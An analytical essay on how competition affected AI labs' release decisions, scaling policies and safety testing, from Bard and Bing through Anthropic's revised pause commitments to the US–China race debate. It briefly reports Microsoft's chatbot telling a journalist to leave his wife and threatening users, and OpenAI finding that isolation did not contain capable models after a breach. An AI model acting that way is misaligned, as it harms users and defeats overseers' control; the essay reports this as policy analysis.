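Google opened Bard to the public in March. Bloomberg reported the following month that the head of Google's AI governance group had overruled a risk evaluation by members of her team, who thought Bard was not ready. She replied that senior leaders had made the decision together and had approved only a limited experiment. Raghavan testified that factual errors were one reason Google had waited, but Google had not solved that problem when it released Bard. Pichai said in a television interview in April that nobody in the field had solved it (Murray, 2023).

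Microsoft's chatbot behaved worse. It told a New York Times journalist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife, and it threatened other users. Microsoft had some warning, because a user in India, where it was testing an earlier version, had complained about the chatbot's hostile answers on a Microsoft support forum in November. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five questions each. It later revealed that the chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4, which its partner OpenAI was still testing for safety when the chatbot launched. OpenAI did not release GPT-4 itself until March.

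"I want people to know that we made them dance," Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge about Google on the day of the launch.

### How much of this was competition?

LaMDA had much the same faults in early 2023 as in early 2022, but Google was far more willing to release it after ChatGPT came out. Because the company and the technology were the same and the competition had changed, this is some of the best evidence that a competitor's move led a developer to lower its precautions.

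Google changed course partly because ChatGPT showed that people would use a chatbot that made things up, which Google had feared the public would not forgive. A company without competitors might have learned the same thing from a private trial and gone ahead, but it probably would not have set a 100-day deadline or announced its product the day before another company's event.

The public would have got a chatbot even without ChatGPT. Character.AI already had one, and OpenAI had been selling access to the underlying technology since 2020. Google's restraint kept LaMDA from the public for perhaps two years, but nobody outside Google could use that time to prepare, because few people knew how good LaMDA was. OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 for much less time, but it publicly explained why and gave outside researchers access.

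Waiting probably hurt Google less than its managers feared in December 2022. Three years later, it had caught up so well that Sam Altman declared a code red of his own at OpenAI, according to *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025). Google could recover from a late start because it had its own chips, billions of users and the profits from search. A small company that waited two years might not have survived, so Google's recovery is poor evidence that other companies can wait.

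### The case for releasing early

OpenAI's leaders defend early release as a safety measure. In a February 2023 statement on planning for AGI, Altman argued that people and institutions need time to adapt, and adapt better to a series of gradually stronger systems than to a single powerful one. On this view, Google did harm by keeping LaMDA private, because doing so left governments unaware of what was coming.

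Clark had come to a similar opinion by then. After Google described a music generator without releasing it, he complained that the future was "locked up in a datacenter" with small groups who were afraid to use their power. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the passage.

People seem to learn much more from using an AI system than from reading about one. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, the United States Senate had held hearings on AI, hundreds of researchers had signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and Britain had hosted an international summit on AI safety. Google's 2021 demonstration of LaMDA had no comparable effect, although LaMDA was a capable chatbot.

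But investors and rivals also learned from the same launch. Microsoft put a reported $10 billion into OpenAI in January 2023 (Fortune, 2023), and Google began its 100-day project. Governments gain no time to prepare if a release gives them a year's warning but also brings dangerous systems a year closer. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which was larger.

The argument is also weaker for a downloadable model, because OpenAI could not have restricted GPT-2 after ten days as Microsoft restricted its chatbot.

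### A delay in 2025

OpenAI faced the GPT-2 decision again in 2025, when it planned its first downloadable language model since 2019. On 11 July, after one earlier delay, Altman postponed the release indefinitely for more safety tests. He explained that once a model's weights (its parameters) "are out, they can't be pulled back".

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2, a downloadable model with a trillion parameters, on the same day, and two other Chinese companies, Alibaba and Zhipu, released strong models before the end of the month. The delay neither caused nor slowed these rivals' releases, which must have been in preparation for some time.

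During the delay, OpenAI trained its own model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, as a malicious user might, and found that even this version stayed below the level it classed as high risk. It then released two models on 5 August, 25 days after the postponement. In its published analysis, OpenAI also compared the dangerous version with downloadable models from other developers, including Kimi K2, and concluded that releasing its own model would add little to what people could already get. It had reasoned the same way in May 2019, when it gave other people's ability to train similar systems as a reason to release the second version of GPT-2.

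## Company promises to pause, from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI and Google made these release decisions one model at a time. In September 2023 Anthropic tried to settle such questions in advance by publishing the first responsible scaling policy, which tied further development or release to safeguards that match a model's dangerous abilities. Anthropic promised to stop if the safeguards were not ready.

The idea came largely from Paul Christiano and from ARC Evals, a non-profit now called METR that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A week after Anthropic's announcement, METR argued that people who thought AI was about to become dangerous and people who thought this far-fetched could not agree on a pause, but could agree on what a company should do if tests found a particular danger. Sceptics had little to lose by signing, since they expected the tests to find nothing for years. Christiano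 wrote that October that even very good policies of this kind would not remove the risk. He also said he would have had significant reservations about them if he had thought they made regulation harder, so he was counting on governments to follow.

### How the first policy worked

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI safety levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It put its own model, Claude 2, at level 2 because the model showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to help an attacker much. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, or if it succeeded at half the tasks in a test of whether it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

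The policy had four parts:

1. **Tests.** Anthropic would test a model for the next level's abilities every three months, and whenever its effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold.
2. **A margin.** It aimed to set the tests so that they gave a warning while a model was still a factor of six short of the real danger. A model could grow only fourfold between tests, so the warning should come in time.
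3. **Safeguards.** Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to make its security good enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal it. Before releasing one, it had to have experts spend dozens of hours on each kind of threat trying to get dangerous help from the model, and fail.
4. **A pause.** If a test gave a warning before the security was ready, Anthropic would stop training.

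Anthropic also promised to manage its "plans and finances to support a pause". In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such rules, the company said it was adopting the policy unilaterally and that the commitment to pause was perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

Anthropic's rules addressed competitors in two places. A footnote allowed the company to lower a model's safety level if dangerous information became easier to find elsewhere, but not if the source was another company's language model. Anthropic said this was to avoid a "race to the bottom". The one exception was for an extreme emergency, when Anthropic might loosen its rules substantially after consulting governments. It applied only if a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if more AI would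 help to stop it, so an ordinary competitor with poor safeguards did not qualify.

### The footnote of October 2024

In version 2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic still promised to restrict release and further training if it lacked the required safeguards and, as a last resort, to delete a model it could not protect. But a footnote to the paragraph on who approves changes added an exception. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own model would add little to the risk. It would then admit how large the overall risk was, including its own share, and press the US government to regulate.

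This reversed the 2023 footnote, under which another company's dangerous model was no excuse. Anthropic left the reversal out of its list of the most notable changes, and introduced that list by saying it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It also replaced the promise about finances with a weaker one, to "set expectations with internal stakeholders" about possible pauses. In May 2025, Anthropic repeated the new footnote word for word in version 2.2.

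A single company can soundly argue that one more dangerous model adds little risk, but the total risk stays high if every company reasons this way. In an invented example, one unguarded model creates a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and a second raises it to 11 percent. If a rival has already dropped its safeguards, a company can truthfully say that dropping its own adds only one percentage point. Once it does, the rival can say that restoring its safeguards would remove only one point, since the other company's model is still unguarded. If both restored them, the risk would fall from 11 percent to almost nothing, but neither has much reason to go first. The same problem arises whenever each developer counts only the danger it adds.

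### What version 3 removed, kept and added

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

- **Removed:** the general promise to stop training or delay release whenever safeguards are missing, and the plan to give each future safety level its own list of required controls.
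- **Kept:** the existing level 3 protections, which Anthropic promises to maintain or improve, a senior employee responsible for the policy, and channels for staff to report violations.
- **Added:** a public roadmap of safety goals that Anthropic does not treat as binding, a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, outside review of some of those reports, and three promises that depend on competitors.

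The three promises are:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| **It is well ahead:** it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor soon will | To delay as long as it keeps a significant lead, until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained |
| **All its close competitors are careful:** each can make that strong argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
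| **One competitor has a better safeguard** that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" meant able to fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic and two competitors all had such models and one competitor was careless, neither promise to delay would apply, because Anthropic would not be well ahead and not all its competitors would be careful. This is the kind of close race that can be most dangerous in the 2013 model. Anthropic has limited its duty to pause to the situations in which pausing harms it least.

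The promises still have some value. The first commits Anthropic to use a large lead to work on safety, and the second resembles the strategy of staying safe as long as rivals do, which did well in long simulated races. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by the risk that others already pose, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and get explicit approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company.

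Readers complained that the new text seemed to rule out other pauses. By version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), Anthropic had added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases its promises did not cover. This is a statement of intent, so nobody could show that Anthropic had broken it.

### The reasons Anthropic gave

In version 3.0, Anthropic described a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for, so it withdrew its promise because of what it expected competitors to do.

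It also wrote that its earlier policy had applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That fairly describes most of the 2023 version, but not the versions in force from October 2024, in which the footnote let it lower its safeguards based on what other developers did.

In a post published the same day, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons that have less to do with rivals. Its test results had been ambiguous, because its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which meant it could no longer argue that the risk was low but did not prove that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but stronger models were available before such studies ended. The American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. A company acting alone might also be unable to meet the highest standards, because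 the research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

A monopolist would have faced the same unclear tests and the same hackers, but it could have waited for better tests and security and lost little except time. Competition raised the losses from waiting so much that companies could not promise to wait.

### The clauses at OpenAI and Google

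OpenAI adopted a similar policy in December 2023 and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) distinguishes "High" from "Critical" abilities. A model with a High ability could, for example, help a beginner make a known biological weapon, and OpenAI will not release such a model without strong safeguards. An example of a Critical ability is producing a new generation of AI in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards a model with a Critical ability would need, and it promised to "halt further development" until it had.

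On the same day, OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

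Anthropic's footnote lacked that last condition, which would prevent a downward spiral in precautions if every developer honoured it. After one company dropped its safeguards, a second could follow only part of the way. The first could not then use the second as an excuse, because the second would still be more careful. But companies keep many of their safeguards secret, and OpenAI makes the comparison itself.

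Google DeepMind's wording is looser than either. The company wrote in its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

| | What would let the company do less | What it must do first |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, September 2023** | A reckless bad actor is about to cause a global catastrophe | Consult governments |
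| **Anthropic, October 2024** | A rival passes a threshold without safeguards, or is about to | Admit the risk and press for regulation |
| **Google DeepMind, February 2025** | Others do not adopt similar protocols | Nothing specific |
| **OpenAI, April 2025** | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm it, announce the change, and stay more careful than the rival |
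| **Anthropic, February 2026** | It is not well ahead, and some close rival is careless | Report on the risks, with board approval if its case rests on rivals |

### Foreseen and underestimated

These plans did address competition. Anthropic named the race to the bottom in its first policy and wrote a rule against joining one, but it underestimated how strong the pressure would be. In 2023 it could imagine loosening its rules only for something like a rogue state about to destroy the world. Thirteen months after the first policy, it allowed for loosening them in response to an ordinary competitor, and by 29 months after the first policy, it had rebuilt the policy around competitors.

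Anthropic explained in 2026 that its original plan had depended on two hopes: that other companies would adopt similar rules, and that governments would see the danger and help by the time models reached the higher levels. The first hope largely came true, and the second did not. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had their own policies within eight months, and OpenAI later noted that two of the reports it had begun to write paralleled Anthropic's. But the rival clauses also spread among the same three companies, within about six months of Anthropic's footnote.

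Six months before Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause, it had justified its existence partly by arguing that others would build powerful AI whatever it did. If that was true, a pause by Anthropic alone would not stop dangerous models from appearing. Anthropic therefore had reason to expect that its staff, investors and customers would eventually ask what the pause was for. The 2023 policy addresses that question only in its emergency clause.

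### Shorter tests and late reports

A policy clause only permits a company to take less care, and the evidence that companies have done so comes mostly from press reports. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's new framework came shortly after reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The main report was by the Financial Times, which spoke to eight people familiar with the tests. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one of them said they found some dangerous abilities only after two months. For newer models, staff and outside groups sometimes got a few days. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure. METR said the same month that it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time.

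OpenAI answered that automation had made testing faster. It also explains in its framework that it now improves its models more often and needs tests that can keep up. This is reasonable, because a small improvement to a model that has already passed needs less testing than a new model. The six months of testing were also less strict than they sound, since Microsoft's chatbot was running on an early GPT-4 before the testing had finished.

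GPT-4o is a clearer case. OpenAI launched it on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests into about a week to meet its launch date, and that staff had received invitations to the launch party before the tests were over. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The launch date, one day before a rival's event, apparently determined how long the tests could last, though nobody has shown that longer tests would have found anything.

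Companies have also released models before publishing their safety reports:

- **Gemini 2.5 Pro:** Google released it in March 2025 and published the first safety document about three weeks later. It had called the first release experimental.
- **GPT-4.1:** OpenAI released it in April 2025 without a report, on the ground that it was not a frontier model.
- **Grok 4:** xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released it in July 2025 and published a report six weeks later. Sam Marks of Anthropic called the launch reckless.

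A company that publishes its report late may still have run the tests, but the delay lets a company in a hurry put its model into customers' hands before outsiders can check those tests.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies jointly promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more signed later. Each promised to say at what point a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that point.

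By March 2025, twelve of the twenty companies that had signed had published policies, according to METR. One of the twelve, xAI, had published only a draft. It missed its own May deadline for the final version and finished it in August. That month, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promise of openness with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Neither company faced a penalty, because the commitments are voluntary.

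The Seoul text makes no exception for a careless rival, so the clauses at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are hard to reconcile with it. The clauses may not breach it, however, because each company decides what risk is intolerable and can later change its decision.

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, describes competition as a reason companies might spend less on testing and precautions, but does not estimate how much testing any company has given up because of a rival. It also finds little evidence on how well the companies' frameworks work in practice. Public evidence goes little further. Outsiders can see when a company launched a model and sometimes how long the company tested it, but not how long the company would have tested it without a rival.

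Some of the loosening had other causes. Anthropic (2026) admits on its page of policy updates that in the first year it finished one round of tests three days late and omitted some standard techniques from other rounds. It then extended the time allowed between rounds from three months to six because the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

### Where safeguards became stricter

Several precautions have become stronger, so competition has not simply worn them away. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its level 3 protections to a new model, Claude Opus 4, although it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. Its rule was to treat a model as having passed a threshold unless it could show otherwise. The protections included classifiers, separate programs that monitor a conversation and block help with biological or chemical weapons. An early version of the classifiers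 had raised running costs by about 24 percent, a substantial expense for a company with close rivals. In July, OpenAI took similar precautions with an agent it had built into ChatGPT, also without proof that the agent needed them.

Eight days before launching Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that the standard no longer required protecting the model from employees with trusted access. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that large numbers of users bypassing the protections were a greater danger. That may be right, but the change made the standard easier to meet just when it was about to apply. No public evidence connects the change to a competitor.

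OpenAI tightened its rules in 2026 after an accident in July, when its models were involved in a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. OpenAI concluded that isolating highly capable models from other computers was not enough to contain them, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). It briefly paused some training, and it now monitors such models in most uses, including every internal use in which they have access to tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes safeguards at each stage from research to public release.

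*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20 percent. OpenAI was also rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* because its newest model, Astra, had come close to the Critical threshold for hacking. If a model crossed that threshold, the 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The rewrite could add the missing safeguards or weaken the requirement to halt, and OpenAI's spending on monitoring suggests it was at least partly adding safeguards. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing with it. But it called a full safety case, the kind of evidence that regulators expect for aircraft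 and nuclear plants, an aspiration.

These cases show that companies will make sacrifices for safety while competing hard. They did so most readily when the danger was specific or something had already gone wrong. The promises of 2023 were meant to ensure that they made such sacrifices before anything went wrong.

### Did Anthropic break its promise?

On a narrow reading, Anthropic broke no promise. It never reached the point at which its policy required it to pause. It had said from the start that it would revise the policy, and it followed its own procedure when it did.

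Critics reply that Anthropic had encouraged people to rely on the promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, confirms that the first version of the policy committed the company to pause. In October 2023, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger defended the approach in an essay called *RSPs are pauses done right*. Anthropic had also written that it expected most changes to the policy to be incremental. A promise to pause has value only if the company keeps it when pausing becomes expensive, and Anthropic withdrew this one as that time approached.

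Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Time magazine that no one would be helped if the company alone stopped training models while competitors were "blazing ahead". METR's policy director, Chris Painter, who had seen a draft, thought the change was understandable but a bad sign for the world. He worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that would set off an alarm.

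Kaplan's argument depends on what competitors do when one company stops. The models by Gan and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that competitors would slow down somewhat, at least if the commitment to stop was credible. A published promise to pause was about as credible a commitment as a company could make without a law, and by withdrawing it Anthropic signaled to its competitors that they should not expect restraint. But Anthropic would probably have lost its place at the frontier during a long pause, since OpenAI and Google are close behind or ahead. Whether that would be bad for safety depends on whether Anthropic is more careful than they are.

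OpenAI's clause drew similar complaints. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the line about rivals, and Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against the race to build AGI, said the race to the bottom was speeding up. Others thought the framework was weak even without this clause. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that it "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI does not say how sure it has to be that its safeguards work. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) bases its conclusion on sorting the framework's statements into what OpenAI demands, encourages and merely allows. For example, OpenAI's leaders can reject an internal group's advice on safeguards. If these critics are right, the clause about rivals weakened the framework less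 than it seemed to.

Anthropic thinks outside bodies should eventually decide whether each developer's safety case is good enough, which would bind its competitors as well. California has had a weaker requirement since January 2026. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, but each company still writes its own and can change it if it publishes the change and the reasons for it.

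## The United States and China

California's law applies to the big American developers but has little power over a company in Beijing or Hangzhou. A government can restrain competition among its own companies, but nobody has that authority over the United States and China, so a rule that covers both countries needs the consent of both. Maxwell Cade expected in 1966 that nations would compete to own thinking machines, and several governments briefly did so in the 1980s. The present contest dates from 2017.

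### The forecast of 2017 and the chip controls of 2022

In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The same month, Harvard's Belfer Center published *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* by Greg Allen and Taniel Chan, who had almost certainly finished writing before they could read the Chinese plan. They argued that AI could change war and espionage as much as nuclear weapons and aircraft had. They wanted the United States to keep its technological lead, support peaceful uses and reduce the risk of catastrophe.

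Allen and Chan were right that governments would come to treat AI as a source of national power. But their report is hard to judge as a neutral forecast, because it was partly a recommendation to officials who could make it come true. Jason Matheny, who then ran the research agency of the American intelligence services, had asked for it. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, he later worked at a national commission on AI that called in 2021 for tighter controls on chip-making equipment. A Wired investigation also named him among the people behind the chip controls of October 2022.

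According to Transformer, Sam Altman told American spy agencies in 2017 that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch, and no evidence of such a project has appeared since.

The first detailed warning about talk of an AI race came at a conference in New Orleans in February 2018, four and a half years before the chip controls. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) accepted that the talk partly reflected real changes, such as China's plan. They argued that both the talk and an actual race could lead developers to cut corners on safety and could make conflict more likely.

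Under those controls, the Biden administration stopped American companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of these chips. Chris McGuire explains in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that there are now two separate supply chains, with American companies designing chips and having most of them made in Taiwan, and Chinese companies designing and making theirs at home. He thinks total computing power matters most, and a country can get some of it by linking large numbers of weaker chips. The head of DeepSeek has complained that his problem is the ban on advanced chips, not money, according to a speaker quoted by IT Brief New Zealand.

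### Two ideas of winning

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for an American victory in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. In one essay, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that whoever has superintelligence will completely dominate whoever does not. He compares this with the 1991 Gulf War, in which a 20-to-30-year lead in military technology let the American side crush the world's fourth-largest army.

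He also argued that his plan would help safety, because a country with a comfortable lead, unlike one in a close race, could use part of that lead to work on alignment at the most dangerous moment. The 2013 model supports this when all competitors know one another's capabilities. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that the plan assumes both that China would not attack first and that American leaders would want to use their lead for safety once they had it.

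In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as *Against racing to AGI* recounts. In July 2025, the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan with "Winning the Race" in its title. The plan prioritised building data centres quickly and removing regulations over alignment.

The administration also resumed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China that summer, which annoyed many national-security experts, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). It later allowed sales of the more powerful H200 on certain conditions. These sales make little sense if the aim is to reach AGI first, and Rendall and colleagues take them as a sign that Washington has not consistently been racing. But several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was near. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, thought America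 would win if the world ran on American technology, and on that view selling chips to China helps. Biden's and Trump's officials both spoke of a race, but they had different goals in mind.

### How far ahead is the leader?

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom looked at past races for strategically important technologies. He found that the leader was typically between a few months and a few years ahead of the next competitor. Cold War dates give a sense of the spread:

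| | First | Second | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Atomic bomb** | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
| **Intercontinental missile test** | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 15 months |
| **Satellite** | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| **Person in orbit** | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, February 1962 | 10 months |

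Epoch AI, a research group, has measured the corresponding gap in AI by combining many tests into one score. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the frontier was American, and Chinese models were seven months behind on average. The gap stayed between four and 14 months.

The scores also allow a comparison between companies. Leading models had been gaining about 15 points a year, so a difference in points can be converted into months:

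| Best model at the end of 2025 | Score | Behind the leader |
|---|---|---|
| **Google:** Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | – |
| **OpenAI:** GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 1.6 months |
| **Anthropic:** Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 | 3.2 months |
| **Alibaba:** Qwen3-Max | 145.3 | 7 months |

The margins of error for Google and OpenAI overlap, so even their order is uncertain.

Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best models anyone can download have been, on average, four months behind the best models that companies keep to themselves. The best downloadable models are Chinese, but this is only a rough guide to China's position. The average difference in ability is 8 points, hardly less than the 8.7 between Google and Alibaba at the end of 2025. The frontier is moving faster, so the same difference now takes less time to cover, and the lag in months has nearly halved since 2025.

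Other measures put the two countries even closer. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports a gap of 2.7 percent in Stanford University's AI Index. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests Moonshot published, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. Moonshot chose which tests to publish, but independent testers ranked the model third in the world.

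Bostrom's estimate was therefore right for the two countries, near the short end of his range, although the leading American companies are closer together than he expected. The forecast's success is modest, because "a few months to a few years" covers most plausible outcomes. Released models are also an imperfect measure, because companies keep their strongest systems private and a real lead could be longer than public tests show.

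### Whether a few months could be decisive

The longest lead in the Cold War table did not bring world domination, which is Bostrom's test of a decisive strategic advantage. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, one reader suggested that the United States could have used its few atomic bombs to dominate the world before the Soviet Union had any. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would probably have responded by overrunning Europe.

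A short lead matters more if technology advances faster. Kokotajlo (2019) accepted that AI might advance gradually in many projects at once, but argued that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years could still be decisive. If AI made all technology advance ten times faster, a country three years ahead would have the equivalent of a 30-year lead at the old pace.

The same calculation applies to the measured gaps. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast of a century's worth of technological progress in a decade, a tenfold acceleration. At that speed, a lead of four to seven months would equal three to six years of ordinary progress. That would be a serious military advantage, but far less than the 20 to 30 years in Aschenbrenner's example. For that lead to equal even 20 years, AI would have to speed up technology by a factor of 34 to 60, and factories and armies would have to keep pace with the new designs.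 The case for a decisive American lead therefore depends on something close to a fast takeoff.

### Racing against rivals who had not entered

In 2022 Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge University, warned that people who feared AI might one day help to start a needless race to build it. His examples were the atomic bomb and the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. In both cases, intelligent and well-meaning Americans believed they were in a desperate race with a dictatorship that had in fact decided not to compete.

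Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for years. German chemists then split the uranium atom, and in August 1939 Szilárd and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the danger of a German bomb. They asked for a link between the government and the physicists, more money for experiments and a supply of uranium, so Belfield exaggerates in treating the letter as a call for the Manhattan Project. The first grant was $6,000, and Roosevelt approved a large effort only in October 1941, after British scientists had calculated that a bomb was feasible.

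Belfield is right about the Germans, though he credits Hitler with a decision that others mostly made. The German army had lost interest in a bomb by early 1942. That June, Albert Speer, the armaments minister, dropped the idea after physicists told him it would take years. The Americans started building their enormous factories for bomb material at about the time the Germans gave up, but didn't learn this until more than two years later.

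Although the race with Germany turned out to be imagined, fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939. Germany had excellent physicists and its own uranium project, and a wrong guess could have been fatal. Belfield himself thinks the scientists were arguably right to start, given what they knew. He guesses that their work brought the bomb forward by perhaps a decade, which nobody can check. It is clearer that the American bomb started a real race with the Soviet Union, whose spies brought home much of the design.

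In the missile case, the fear was much less accurate. After the Soviet Union launched its first satellite in 1957, the CIA and the US Air Force expected it to have several hundred intercontinental missiles within a few years, but in 1961 it had about four. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst at RAND, had worked 70-hour weeks on how to deter a surprise Soviet missile attack.

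Here Belfield's account needs several corrections:

- **The start:** the United States had given its missile programme the highest priority in 1955, two years before the scare. The supposed gap enlarged the programme but did not create it.
- **The discovery:** Belfield dates it to an intelligence estimate of June 1961, but that estimate still gave the Soviet Union 50 to 100 launchers. The figure fell to between 10 and 25 in September, after analysts had studied new satellite photographs. The figure of four comes from Ellsberg's memoir.
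- **The reaction:** Belfield presents the largest nuclear test in history, on 30 October 1961, as a response to a speech in which an American official revealed that there was no gap. Khrushchev had announced the test four days before that speech.

None of this means the missile gap was real, and what the United States did next further supports Belfield's argument. It knew by late 1961 that it was well ahead, yet it went on to deploy 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles. Ellsberg later wrote that he and his colleagues had been "working conscientiously, obsessively, on a wrong problem".

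These two cases were chosen because the fear was false, so they can't show how often such fears are false. American officials made the opposite mistake about the Soviet atomic bomb, which arrived years before most of them expected. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme partly because its leaders wrongly assumed that the Americans were cheating too.

Belfield predicted that the most likely needless sprint would be an American one, driven by fear of a Chinese project. Within about two and a half years, Aschenbrenner and the congressional commission had both called for something similar, though no government has yet started such a sprint.

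### Is China trying to get there first?

Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, who had co-written the 2018 warning, argued in 2025 that this was the same mistake again. He and Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy, wrote in The Wire China that China did not appear to be racing towards AGI. Most of its influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close. Its leaders had not made AGI a national goal, and wanted AI mainly to raise productivity as the country moved away from cheap exports. There was no sign of a state project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. In a longer essay that year, ÓhÉigeartaigh called the US–China race for global dominance largely a fiction. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the actual race to AGI is mainly among American companies, and many of the people promoting the idea of a US–China race stand to gain from it.

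Chinese policy documents support much of this. Transformer points out that the government's main AI strategy, AI+, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a serious state project would probably require. Zhipu, one of the best-known Chinese developers, had raised about $2 billion in all, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI.

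Much of this argument comes from a small group of people. The Transformer article is based on a paper its author wrote with ÓhÉigeartaigh, on whom Rendall and colleagues also rely. But independent specialists on China, such as Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, read the official documents in much the same way.

The argument is weaker where it infers what China wants from what China does. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, explains that it would make no sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on computing power, because they have fewer advanced chips and less money. China may therefore be moving slowly towards AGI because it cannot move faster. If so, its restraint could end when its own chip factories catch up.

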